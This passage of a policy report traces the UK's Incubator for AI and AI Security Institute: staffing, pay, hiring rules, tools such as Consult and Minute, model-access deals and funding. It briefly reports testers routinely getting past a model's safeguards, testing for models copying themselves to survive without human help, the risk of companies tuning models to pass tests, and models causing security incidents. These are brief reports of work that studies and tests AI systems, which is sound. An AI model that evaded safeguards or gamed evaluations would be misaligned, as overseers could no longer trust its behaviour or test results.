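Dowden said at the launch that he wanted "a hit squad, a sort of crack squad", according to the technology site Fudzilla. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Gov.UK Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the founding statement, which promised "highly empowered technical experts" to help departments use AI. Labour ministers later said i.AI could eventually target up to £45 billion in annual savings, the figure MPs criticised in 2026.

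The Cabinet Office already had a software team with the same initials, the Incubator for Automation and Innovation. It was set up in 2022 and also used rapid prototyping, according to its *About us* page.

Dowden's version started with 30 technical experts under Laura Gilbert, the director of analysis and data science at No 10 (Bew 2024, *Welcome to the i.AI*). In February 2024 Dowden announced 40 more staff, who would turn early tools into products for the whole of government. By mid-2026 the team had about 60 people, according to i.AI's *About us* page, so it was still smaller than he had planned.

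He also announced £110 million for AI in public services, according to Imperial College London's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial*. That plan included work with the NHS, so salaries are a better guide to i.AI's own budget. Wani (2026), in *How to build an AI team in government*, puts an i.AI engineer's salary at £105,000 to £115,000, or £163,000 to £178,000 a year with pension and overheads. If all 60 staff were engineers, the team would cost roughly £10 million a year. Not all of them are, so the true figure is probably lower.

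Wani, who helped write a guide to i.AI for other governments, compares this with the £198,000 to £308,000 that a large firm charges for a year of a consultant's time. i.AI is cheaper by this comparison, although a department can stop paying a consultant when the project ends. AI companies pay far more than i.AI does. Fudzilla reported that OpenAI's software engineers started on about $238,000 and could earn over $1 million. Former i.AI staff now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others have gone to the NHS and the Ministry of Justice.

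### From prototype to product

Ideas for tools came from i.AI's own staff, from ministers and senior officials, and from hackathons, where programmers build something in a day or two. The team built a prototype, tested it with users, and then either developed it further, handed it to a department or stopped work on it. James Lowe of i.AI warned in a 2025 talk that a team can easily end up with an impressive demonstration that nobody uses, according to *Insights*, i.AI's list of its evaluations and blog posts.

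The Incubator stopped building Medguard, a tool to help pharmacists check prescriptions, because the available data were too poor. The team instead used real NHS records to study how well an AI system could do this work. In 277 cases that experts reviewed, the system detected every known prescribing issue but raised false alarms in 17% of patients. According to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, it identified everything relevant and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. Most of its failures came from poor reasoning about the individual patient. The team published 45 of the cases in detail, which should help anyone who tries again.

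### Redbox: overtaken by commercial products

Redbox, named after the red cases in which ministers carry their papers, was a chatbot that could summarise documents and draft briefings. A civil servant had suggested it at a No 10 hackathon. It gave officials several language models in one place, and i.AI held a single account with the suppliers, so users did not have to worry about licences or permission. This met a need. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided.

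Much of the early evidence on Redbox came from users' impressions. One user at the Department for Business and Trade called its summaries "invaluable" (DBT, 2024). Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024) used it to summarise ten transcripts and described the answers as generally good, with some poorer ones. A more formal programme evaluated it alongside Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to DSIT's official record of the tool.

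More than 6,000 civil servants had used Redbox by October 2025, when i.AI announced that it was shutting the tool down. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, later told MPs that several of i.AI's pilots had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", as Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports.

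His reasoning makes sense, because a team of 60 should not try to compete with Microsoft. But the evidence for the commercial alternative was also mixed. Hill notes that officials in the largest Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day and those in the Department for Work and Pensions 19 minutes, while the trade department found no conclusive evidence of a productivity gain. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were missing from the main catalogues departments use to buy technology, so describing commercial tools as "widely available" was a slight overstatement.

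One version of Redbox survived. The trade department had spent two years adapting the code for its own staff, who handle sensitive documents. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that the department kept its version when i.AI retired the original code in December 2025, and renamed it DBT Assist.

### Consult: the best-tested product

Departments regularly ask the public to comment on their plans, and officials must then read and sort thousands of written answers. Consult uses a language model to suggest themes for each question. Officials check and approve the themes, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more of them.

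The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as filler injections. Experts also reviewed every answer, which allowed i.AI to compare their choices with Consult's. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, give the result as an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. The F1 score combines precision, here the share of Consult's labels that the experts agreed with, and recall, the share of the experts' labels that Consult found:

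F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.76, about a quarter of Consult's labels would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the correct ones. Consult still ranked the themes from most to least common in almost the same order as the experts did, perhaps because errors spread fairly evenly across themes would barely change the order. It is therefore safer to rely on Consult for identifying the public's main concerns than for finding a single unusual argument.

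The team repeated the exercise with three other consultations.

| Consultation | Responses | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 | Almost the same ranking of themes; approving the themes was mentally demanding |
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 | Reviewers made no changes to 64–69% of responses |
| DSIT, digital inclusion | 800 | Staff found themes faster but still had to read every response to write the report |
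| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits and work | Over 85,000 | Reviewers made no changes to 73% of responses; no evidence of bias |

These results are good, but i.AI evaluated its own tool, and the reviewers could see Consult's suggestions. In the benefits consultation they took only 19 seconds per response, and some may have accepted a plausible suggestion without much thought. But human reviewers disagree with each other, so no tool could match all of them. For 83% of the water responses, at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult.

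Consult has since supported 38 consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* page, which claims savings of tens of thousands of hours and millions of pounds. The government plans to offer Consult to every central department from 2027, after more testing.

### Minute: handed to other departments

Minute records a meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary in whatever format the user needs. According to the product page, *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, it cut the time needed to write up a one-hour meeting by an hour in early tests in central government, and a full, quality-assured analysis will follow. In 2025 i.AI tried Minute with 400 users in 22 councils, although the Local Government Association's report *Community led innovation in local government* gives the number of councils as 25.

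Saving time is only part of what matters when the notes concern a child at risk or a homeless family. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about transcription tools in general. Many said the tools saved time, but the social workers' views differed widely on the tools' accuracy and on who was responsible for checking the output. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports the institute's view that evaluations had put efficiency ahead of the effect on people.

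Two ministries took over Minute and adapted it. The Ministry of Justice built Justice Transcribe for probation officers. It had 1,000 users by October 2025, and early results showed that it halved the time they spent on notes. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is building Local Transcribe, first for council housing officers. The ministry's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) explains that the tool must work offline during home visits and that an officer must check every draft before it goes into a case file. The ministry hopes to have about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of March 2027, well over a year after Justice Transcribe reached that number.

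### What the merger changed

Dowden, the unit's sponsor, lost office at the July 2024 election, and days later the new government moved i.AI from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. The unit kept working. In January 2025 it merged into the enlarged GDS, as the official notice *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* records.

After the merger the team kept its name, its own website with a careers page, and salaries well above the civil service norm, but it had less control over what it worked on. In spring 2026 Murray told MPs that replacing outdated government computer systems was "our most urgent task". He closed Redbox, Medguard, Parlex (a parliamentary search tool) and Caddy (an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice). He moved staff to problems in areas such as social housing and education. DSIT had been testing Parlex with government teams only six months earlier.

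Some of these closures were easy to justify, since Redbox was already shut and Medguard had become a research report. Caddy's closure is harder to explain. In a randomised trial, it halved the time advisers took to answer questions and doubled their confidence in the answers. More than 40 local offices used it, and over 70 more were waiting for it. It also helped people on the front line, where Murray said he wanted to concentrate. *Building better frontline services*, which i.AI updated after the change of prime minister in July, still lists Caddy as live. Citizens Advice may have kept it going, or that part of the page may be out of date.

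The case that the merger gave i.AI more reach rests largely on Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records. By June 2026, about a year after its launch, every local planning authority in England could use it. The government initially said Extract could do one to two hours of manual work in under a minute. But when i.AI evaluated it with more than 30 authorities and over 400 records, staff still had to check and correct the drafts. The estimated saving in total time was about half, which is still large for a product available across England.

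Much of this reach may not have come from GDS. i.AI worked on Extract with the housing ministry, which is responsible for planning policy, and Minute spread through two other ministries. The fastest growth came when the Ministry of Justice copied the code and assigned its own staff to it. Hill thinks government should generally work this way. He argues that central teams tend to produce pilots that never grow, and he wants centrally funded technical teams inside departments. Accenture, which sells technology services to governments, supported his research, but i.AI's record fits his argument fairly well.

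The evidence that the merger slowed i.AI is also indirect. Consult had its first live test in February 2025, a month after the merger, and will not be open to all departments before 2027. But DSIT had said from the start that it would test the tool further before deciding on a wider rollout, which was sensible for software that summarises what the public thinks. Wani blames poor data for many of the difficulties in expanding public sector AI, since NHS records are fragmented and most old council records are on paper or otherwise need manual work. An independent i.AI would have faced the same problem.

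### Where i.AI went after July 2026

Burnham moved GDS to DCMS and responsibility for AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, so i.AI could have gone to either department. The government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention i.AI, and neither does the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), which gives the new AI Taskforce the lead on adoption.

i.AI most likely stayed with GDS and so moved to DCMS. The government's page on Consult and Extract, updated in May 2026 or later, places i.AI in GDS, but that text may predate the July changes. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old DSIT still had no new department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*), so i.AI's position may not have been settled by then.

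Moving i.AI to DCMS would separate it from the officials who decide how the civil service adopts AI. Returning it to the Cabinet Office, where Dowden started it, would separate it from the people who run the government's digital systems. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warns that splitting AI from digital and data policy makes good decisions harder. The team was still publishing under its own name in September, and it plans to release Extract's code by the end of 2026 so that other public bodies can adapt it, as they did with Redbox and Minute.

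## How the AI Security Institute was built

AISI began as a plan to help Britain build and use AI, which is closer to the Incubator for AI's job than to what AISI does now. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on huge amounts of data that people can use for many tasks. According to the UK government, the money would pay for infrastructure for these models and for AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Setting a global example on safety was one of several aims ministers had for the taskforce.

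### From adoption to safety

The priorities changed within weeks. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by turning from AI's economic opportunities to its risks, and that each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped design the taskforce, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but until then had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic.

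In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. He had founded the startup Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on progress in AI since 2018. Like Kate Bingham at the Vaccine Taskforce, he was an investor with ties to the companies he would deal with. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, including an early stake in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hogarth told the newspaper that selling had been "expensive" but right.

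The government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most advanced models. The next month Sunak announced that it would become an institute. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. AISI opened on 2 November, the last day of the first global AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park.

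AISI took over only the taskforce's safety research and testing. Policy teams in DSIT kept responsibility for finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. AISI therefore had a single task, as startup units typically do and the original taskforce did not. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT said that the institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for decisions to release models.

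DSIT also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed the money. This condition was much looser than the Behavioural Insights Team's sunset clause, since it set no date or target. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called the arrangement "a permanent footing", but it depended on ministers keeping their promise, because Parliament had not put it into law.

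### A startup under Treasury rules

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government", and in a note at the end it added that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Both descriptions are partly true.

The taskforce had real access to the prime minister. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, while the head of an ordinary DSIT team would have answered to more senior officials. Sunak also provided some of his own staff. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led the work to set up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. These arrangements clearly departed from normal civil service practice, though earlier startup units had similar access.

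Hogarth did not control the money. DSIT's permanent secretary was the accounting officer, and the Treasury applied the same controls as it did to the rest of the department. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) describes the researchers as working beside a team of civil servants, overseen by an official who reported to the permanent secretary. The "delegated authority" that ministers promised in June therefore seems to have meant little for spending. These rules still took up a lot of time in 2026. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advertisement asked for someone who could deal with Treasury processes in the morning and talk to research engineers about AI models in the afternoon.

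### Finding the first researchers

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in the field. The total rose from three in June 2023 to more than 50 in September and 150 at the end of October.

This is an impressive rate of hiring for any public body, but the measure is a little generous because it counts experience rather than work done, and some of the best-known recruits were part-time or did not stay long. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced in October, had moved on by February to "other ways of collaborating". *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth 2024), the unit's third progress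 report, puts the total at only 168 years of experience by January.

That report also described progress in hiring. In July 2023 a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in early 2024. AISI then had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

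### The agreement with the Civil Service Commission

AISI's clearest departure from ordinary practice was a hiring arrangement it agreed with the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, and an open civil service competition can hardly be that quick. AISI could have used individual recruitment exceptions, but the Commission had to approve each one in advance for salaries at director level or above, and AISI expected to make many such appointments.

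In its business case, DSIT argued that the team had an urgent task and needed specialist skills that it could not find elsewhere in government. The Civil Service Commission responded by piloting what it calls class approvals. The Commission approved a type of job before AISI had chosen anyone to do it, and AISI could then make several appointments without seeking permission for each one.

The Commission's conditions were that AISI hire only for certain kinds of role, put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and report its appointments regularly. It first allowed a small number of posts and raised the limit as it gained confidence in AISI's reporting, an approach it calls "earned autonomy". The Commission publishes the names of appointees paid at or above the minimum for Pay Band 2, the director grade.

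The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people whom departments reported between April and October 2025, and 15 of them worked for AISI. The true number may be higher, because the list omits names withheld for confidentiality. The 15 included the heads of testing and alignment (the study of whether AI systems behave as intended) and several software and research engineers. An engineer at AISI could therefore be paid like a civil service director without managing a large team.

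All 15 had temporary 24-month appointments. If they started around the time AISI reported them, most of their terms will end in 2027.

The Commission usually considers senior appointments by exception one at a time. Owen (2025) reports in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* that the Commission considered 442 cases in the first 11 months of 2025, 176 of them at director level or above. It approves a whole class of senior posts much less often, and says it does so only where there is a compelling need.

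The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. The other 18 people on its list were all secondees. Twelve were lawyers who joined the competition regulator for five to eight months. The rest included four academics advising the Foreign Office and an adviser on improving schools. Some of these programmes may have used bulk approvals, which cover a group of people the department has already named.

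A weakness of this arrangement is that demanding interviews can show that a candidate is good, but not that nobody better would have applied. Frontier AI is also a small field where many experts know each other. AISI reduced this problem by advertising many of its jobs, and Hogarth ended several of his progress reports by inviting readers to apply.

### Pay

AISI pays its technical staff well by civil service standards but poorly by AI industry standards. The table compares the highest pay for staff below its senior leaders, as The New York Times reported in May 2026, with other salaries.

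| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| AISI staff below senior leadership, maximum | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| AISI deputy director for talent and operations | £81,000 to £117,800 |
| Incubator for AI engineer | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| OpenAI software engineer, reported starting pay | About $238,000 (£177,000) |
| Offers that many AISI staff gave up | Millions of dollars |

The deputy director sits on AISI's executive committee and manages its hiring, finance and security, but can earn less than some of the specialists. This is normal in a technology company but unusual in the civil service.

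The highest salary is still well below what OpenAI was reported to pay a new engineer. TIME reports that Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to join the British government, where she became chief technology officer of AISI. That month the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) told potential recruits, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which fits the two-year appointments. People who test a company's models may therefore hope to work there next. The taskforce said from the start that the usual rules on jobs after government would apply, but applying them too strictly would have made recruitment even harder.

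### Computers, advisers and partners

Hogarth wanted his researchers to have the same resources as they would at an AI company, including powerful computers. No 10's data science team helped at first. AISI then received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of publicly funded supercomputers. Government researchers had used public supercomputers before, but few teams get priority. The computers were more useful for AISI's own research, such as studying how models work internally, than for testing unreleased models, because those ran on the companies' machines.

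The taskforce had an advisory board, as the Behavioural Insights Team did in 2010, but its membership was more unusual. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, sat with the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. This mix was practical because the unit wanted to find out whether AI could help people make weapons, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

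Departments routinely work with outside organisations, but Hogarth's choice of partners was more distinctive because many were small specialist groups rather than large consultancies. ARC Evals, for example, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. The two founders of another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the taskforce on secondment. The network grew to 11 organisations by October 2023, according to Hogarth (2023), and to more than 20 by February 2024.

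Hogarth published his first progress report 11 weeks after starting, and three more by May 2024. He compared them to the updates startups send their investors, and they don't read like ordinary government documents. In one he admitted that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'". The Government Digital Service had used blogs in a similar way to attract recruits. But the reports contained much more about AISI's growth than about its findings. The institute often kept private its test results and whether companies had acted on them, citing security and commercial confidentiality.

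### Negotiating access to the models

Sunak announced in June 2023 that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but officials had not yet worked out what this meant. According to TIME, they first asked for the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could do the tests they wanted by typing questions into a chat window. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, and decided that keeping good relations with the companies was more important.

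Testing on a company's own computers also created a risk that company staff could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

AISI kept classified information out of the models. Irving said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that could give detailed help with the harmless virus could also help with the dangerous one.

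At Bletchley Park, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, also on a voluntary basis. Sunak said binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually, but that it was better to move quickly without them, according to Bracknell News.

### What AISI had produced by early 2025

Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its staff used three main methods. They ran automated tests that asked a model hundreds of questions to get a quick idea of its abilities. They had experts question the model in depth about realistic threats. They also ran trials in which people such as computer science students attempted a potentially harmful task, to see whether AI made them better at it.

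At least three of the 16 were leading models that AISI tested before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three companies whose leaders met Sunak in May 2023 had therefore each kept their promise at least once. TIME's sources said the Gemini test found no significant new risks. In joint tests with its American counterpart, AISI found that a version of Claude was better than any model they had previously tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. The testers could also "routinely" get around its safeguards.

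AISI published its first test results in May 2024, on models that were already public. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that even basic tricks could defeat these models' safeguards.

The same month, AISI released Inspect, the software its own staff used for testing. Inspect lets a tester write a set of tasks and run it on different models, which makes the results easier to compare. The UK government made it free for anyone to use and announced that AISI, No 10 and the Incubator for AI would work together on more open-source safety tools. By November 2024, other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect, and AISI had added dozens of ready-made tests.

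Inspect is probably the most durable thing AISI made in this period. People can use it to test models that are already public without relying on any company's goodwill, and others could keep developing it if a minister closed AISI.

AISI also did a good deal of diplomatic work. It provided the staff for an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and 30 countries supported, and published an interim version in May 2024. It signed an agreement with the new American institute in April 2024 and announced plans for an office in San Francisco. By its first anniversary there were ten similar bodies around the world. The American one had about a tenth of AISI's budget.

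By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, up from the one Hogarth had found less than a year earlier. Sunak, its sponsor, lost the general election that July, but the new Labour government kept the institute. AISI had not yet shown that its tests made AI safer. Ilott and Leung said the tests were not "government safety certificates", and Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every risk.

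### Dependence on the companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) made the main early case against voluntary access. It cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models. When companies cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts to a model and read the answers. They could not examine its training data. A company could also change a model after AISI tested it, so the results might not apply to the version the public used.

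The Ada Lovelace Institute's most serious complaint was that AISI could not stop the release of a model, whatever it found. It compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own products and no regulator can refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators the right to see models and training data, and the power to block models that appeared unsafe. It also argued that testing a model in isolation is a poor guide to the safety of a product built on it, so AISI should work with the regulators of particular industries. It expected a proper system to be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested charging the industry.

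Ministers and AISI's staff replied, reasonably, that the government had to understand the technology before it could regulate it. Sunak had asked in October 2023 how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. DSIT's founding paper made a similar argument. The Ada Lovelace Institute's own research lends this some support, since it found that existing tests could not establish whether a model was safe. A regulator with the power to block models in 2023 would have had little reliable evidence for deciding which ones to block.

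But weak tests are also a reason to want better access. Irving thought that, with the access AISI then had, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could be done only inside the companies. The dispute over model weights had already shown that officials would be cautious about asking for more. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that such a concern was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

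The case for building expertise first is therefore a better reason for AISI to have started without legal powers than for it to continue without them. By November 2024, its leaders seemed to agree. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models and planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung called this plan a critical step towards "the power and independence" that AISI needed.

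## The AI Security Institute since its renaming: new sponsors, leaders, money and limits

In 2024 AISI's leaders hoped that Labour would soon give the institute legal powers. Two years later it still could not make a company share a model, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It depended on ministers who wanted to keep it and companies willing to cooperate. In the second half of 2026 Britain got a new prime minister, and the institute got a new department and new directors. For a few weeks in the same period, the American government restricted the institute's access to the models it most wanted to test.

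### The new name

Labour kept AISI after the 2024 election, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he told Parliament that its staff worked on serious AI risks with security implications. His examples were people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Other teams in his department dealt with bias and discrimination. Kyle said that security had always been the institute's priority and that the new name described its work better.

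He also gave AISI new work. A criminal misuse team would study AI-enabled crime with the Home Office. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and other security bodies. Kyle wanted AISI to test models from every country, open or closed. Anyone can download an open model, so AISI can test one without asking the developer.

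The change probably strengthened AISI. A minister with no interest in AI safety will still worry about cyberattacks, and the Home Office and the security agencies now have their own reasons to want the institute to continue. Kyle also stressed that AISI's work did not focus on freedom of speech, and he praised American companies for taking security seriously. Both remarks may have been meant partly for Washington.

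AISI doesn't seem to have dropped its research on risks that are less immediate or harder to describe as security problems, which was the danger when it was renamed. Kyle himself acknowledged that AI models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. In June 2026 the institute's research agenda still included alignment, ways to control AI systems that misbehave, and society's resilience to AI. Through its Alignment Project, AISI had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams around the world. It had grown to about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, compared with just over 30 technical researchers two years earlier.

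### A move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when he broke up DSIT. In its fact sheet, the government said the Cabinet Office would lead on getting the civil service to use AI, and that AI strategy, AI adoption and AISI would all move there to help. It gave no separate reason for moving AISI, even though AISI's job is to test models and study their risks. AISI seems to have moved mainly because the rest of the government's AI work was moving.

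AISI appears to be part of the Cabinet Office, which announced the institute's new vice-chair in September. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works both there and in the business department. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT, which Burnham had abolished four months earlier, but this looks like an oversight.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that combines No 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The Taskforce runs the government's overall AI strategy with support from a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Burnham wants it to find ways to use AI to increase growth and improve public services.

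This is close to the original job of the Foundation Model Taskforce. As with DSIT, one department is responsible for both AI adoption and safety testing, although separate teams do the work.

Having the Taskforce so close could help or hurt AISI. The people who decide how government uses AI can easily ask AISI's researchers which models they trust. But the minister who oversees AISI, which looks for reasons to be careful, also wants AI in public services quickly. He could come under pressure to borrow AISI's engineers for more popular projects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against having them lead the rollout of AI in the public sector.

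So far the move has probably strengthened AISI, since it is now nearer to the prime minister and has kept its name and its own leaders. But GDS lost much of its authority while in the Cabinet Office, so being there guarantees little. AISI will face a harder test in 2027, when many of the two-year appointments it reported in 2025 run out. The Civil Service Commission agreed to AISI's unusual hiring arrangement after DSIT argued for it, and the Cabinet Office will have to show that AISI still needs it.

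### Changes at the top

Two of the people who built AISI's research teams left their full-time jobs there. Geoffrey Irving, who had become chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons. He planned to start an alignment research non-profit and keep advising AISI. Jade Leung stepped back at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

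| Person | Earlier role | Role after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Founding chair | Chair |
| Ollie Ilott | First director | A director general in DSIT by June 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair, and security adviser to the AI Taskforce |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Adviser |
| Henry de Zoete | Led the work to set up AISI as Sunak's AI adviser | Director |
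| Nate Burnikell | – | Director |

Neither departure looks like the result of a quarrel. GDS's founders, by contrast, left in 2015 amid rumours that the head of the civil service did not support their plans. Irving called AISI his favourite job to date and thought government rules had become less of a nuisance over time. In his experience, a team that uses its freedom to get results tends to receive more freedom. He had reason to be positive because he was trying to recruit his replacement, but he could have left without writing anything.

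AISI lost a useful connection when Leung left. She had been the prime minister's adviser on AI while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer, so one of the institute's leaders had regular business in No 10. The adviser's job covered much more than safety. Narayan thanked her for a deal on AI with Ukraine and for setting up "AI Growth Zones" around the country. When she stepped back, the government promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course". Her new role with the AI Taskforce keeps some of the connection, but she is also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

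AISI had started looking for new leaders in June, when it advertised for a director and a chief research officer to run the institute as equals. The director would be in charge of policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer of the science. The Vaccine Taskforce had divided its leadership in a similar way.

The two jobs had equal status, but the chief research officer would earn at least £67,500 more than the director. The AI Security Institute expected the director to stay for at least three years but asked the chief research officer for only one. Neither period is binding. People who did not meet the normal civil service nationality rules could also apply for the research job, although they might have to wait longer to start. Candidates for both posts faced an informal "fireside chat", a take-home task and an exercise with staff before the usual interview panel.

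About seven weeks after the advertisements appeared, Burnham announced the end of the department that had placed them. AISI still had a new director by early September, which is quick for a senior civil service appointment during a reorganisation. When AISI wrote to Burnham in November, it described both de Zoete and Burnikell as directors and did not mention a chief research officer. It is unclear whether anyone has that job or whether AISI changed its plan.

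De Zoete's appointment is a good sign for the institute's survival because he worked on AI for a Conservative prime minister and now runs AISI under a Labour one. The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit never seemed useful to both parties, and the coalition abolished it soon after Labour lost power.

Scientific leadership is a bigger worry. Specialists who could earn far more elsewhere came to AISI partly to work with well-known researchers, and it now has to find another one of Irving's standing. It can offer candidates much more than when he joined, including a large technical team and plenty of completed work. But other employers, soon to include Irving himself, also want people who can lead this research.

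### The October budget

In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million for AISI, five days before the budget. They also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money followed several months of growing concern about AI safety, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during tests.

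The government has also announced larger sums for a wider range of work. Because the figures are easy to confuse, the table lists them separately. The budget total comes from *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | The Foundation Model Taskforce, including AI infrastructure and public services |
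| November 2023 | The 2024–25 budget again each year until the end of the decade | AISI, if it could show that it still needed the money |
| Last Spending Review | £200 million | AI and cyber security more widely |
| October 2026 | £500 million | Testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils |
| October 2026 | £120 million | AISI |

The £120 million is presumably part of the £500 million, which would give AISI about a quarter of the new money. If the £120 million has to last three years, it will add £40 million a year.

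£120 million is a lot for an organisation of 200 people. AISI pays staff other than its senior leaders at most £145,000, or about £187,000 with the employer's pension contribution. If all 200 cost that much, the total would be about £37 million a year, and £120 million would cover roughly three years. Most earn less, and AISI already had a budget, so it can hire many more people, buy more computing power or give more grants to outside researchers.

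The new money strengthened AISI. It goes beyond what Sunak's government promised in 2023, and it comes from a different party. It also makes early closure less likely, because Burnham would have to explain why he had spent so much on something he no longer wanted. A later prime minister would not have to explain that. Nor does funding guarantee influence, since GDS received its most generous funding in the years when departments were starting to ignore it. AISI also cannot use the money to force an American company to share a model, a limit on its power that it had discovered the month before.

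### The White House and the withheld models

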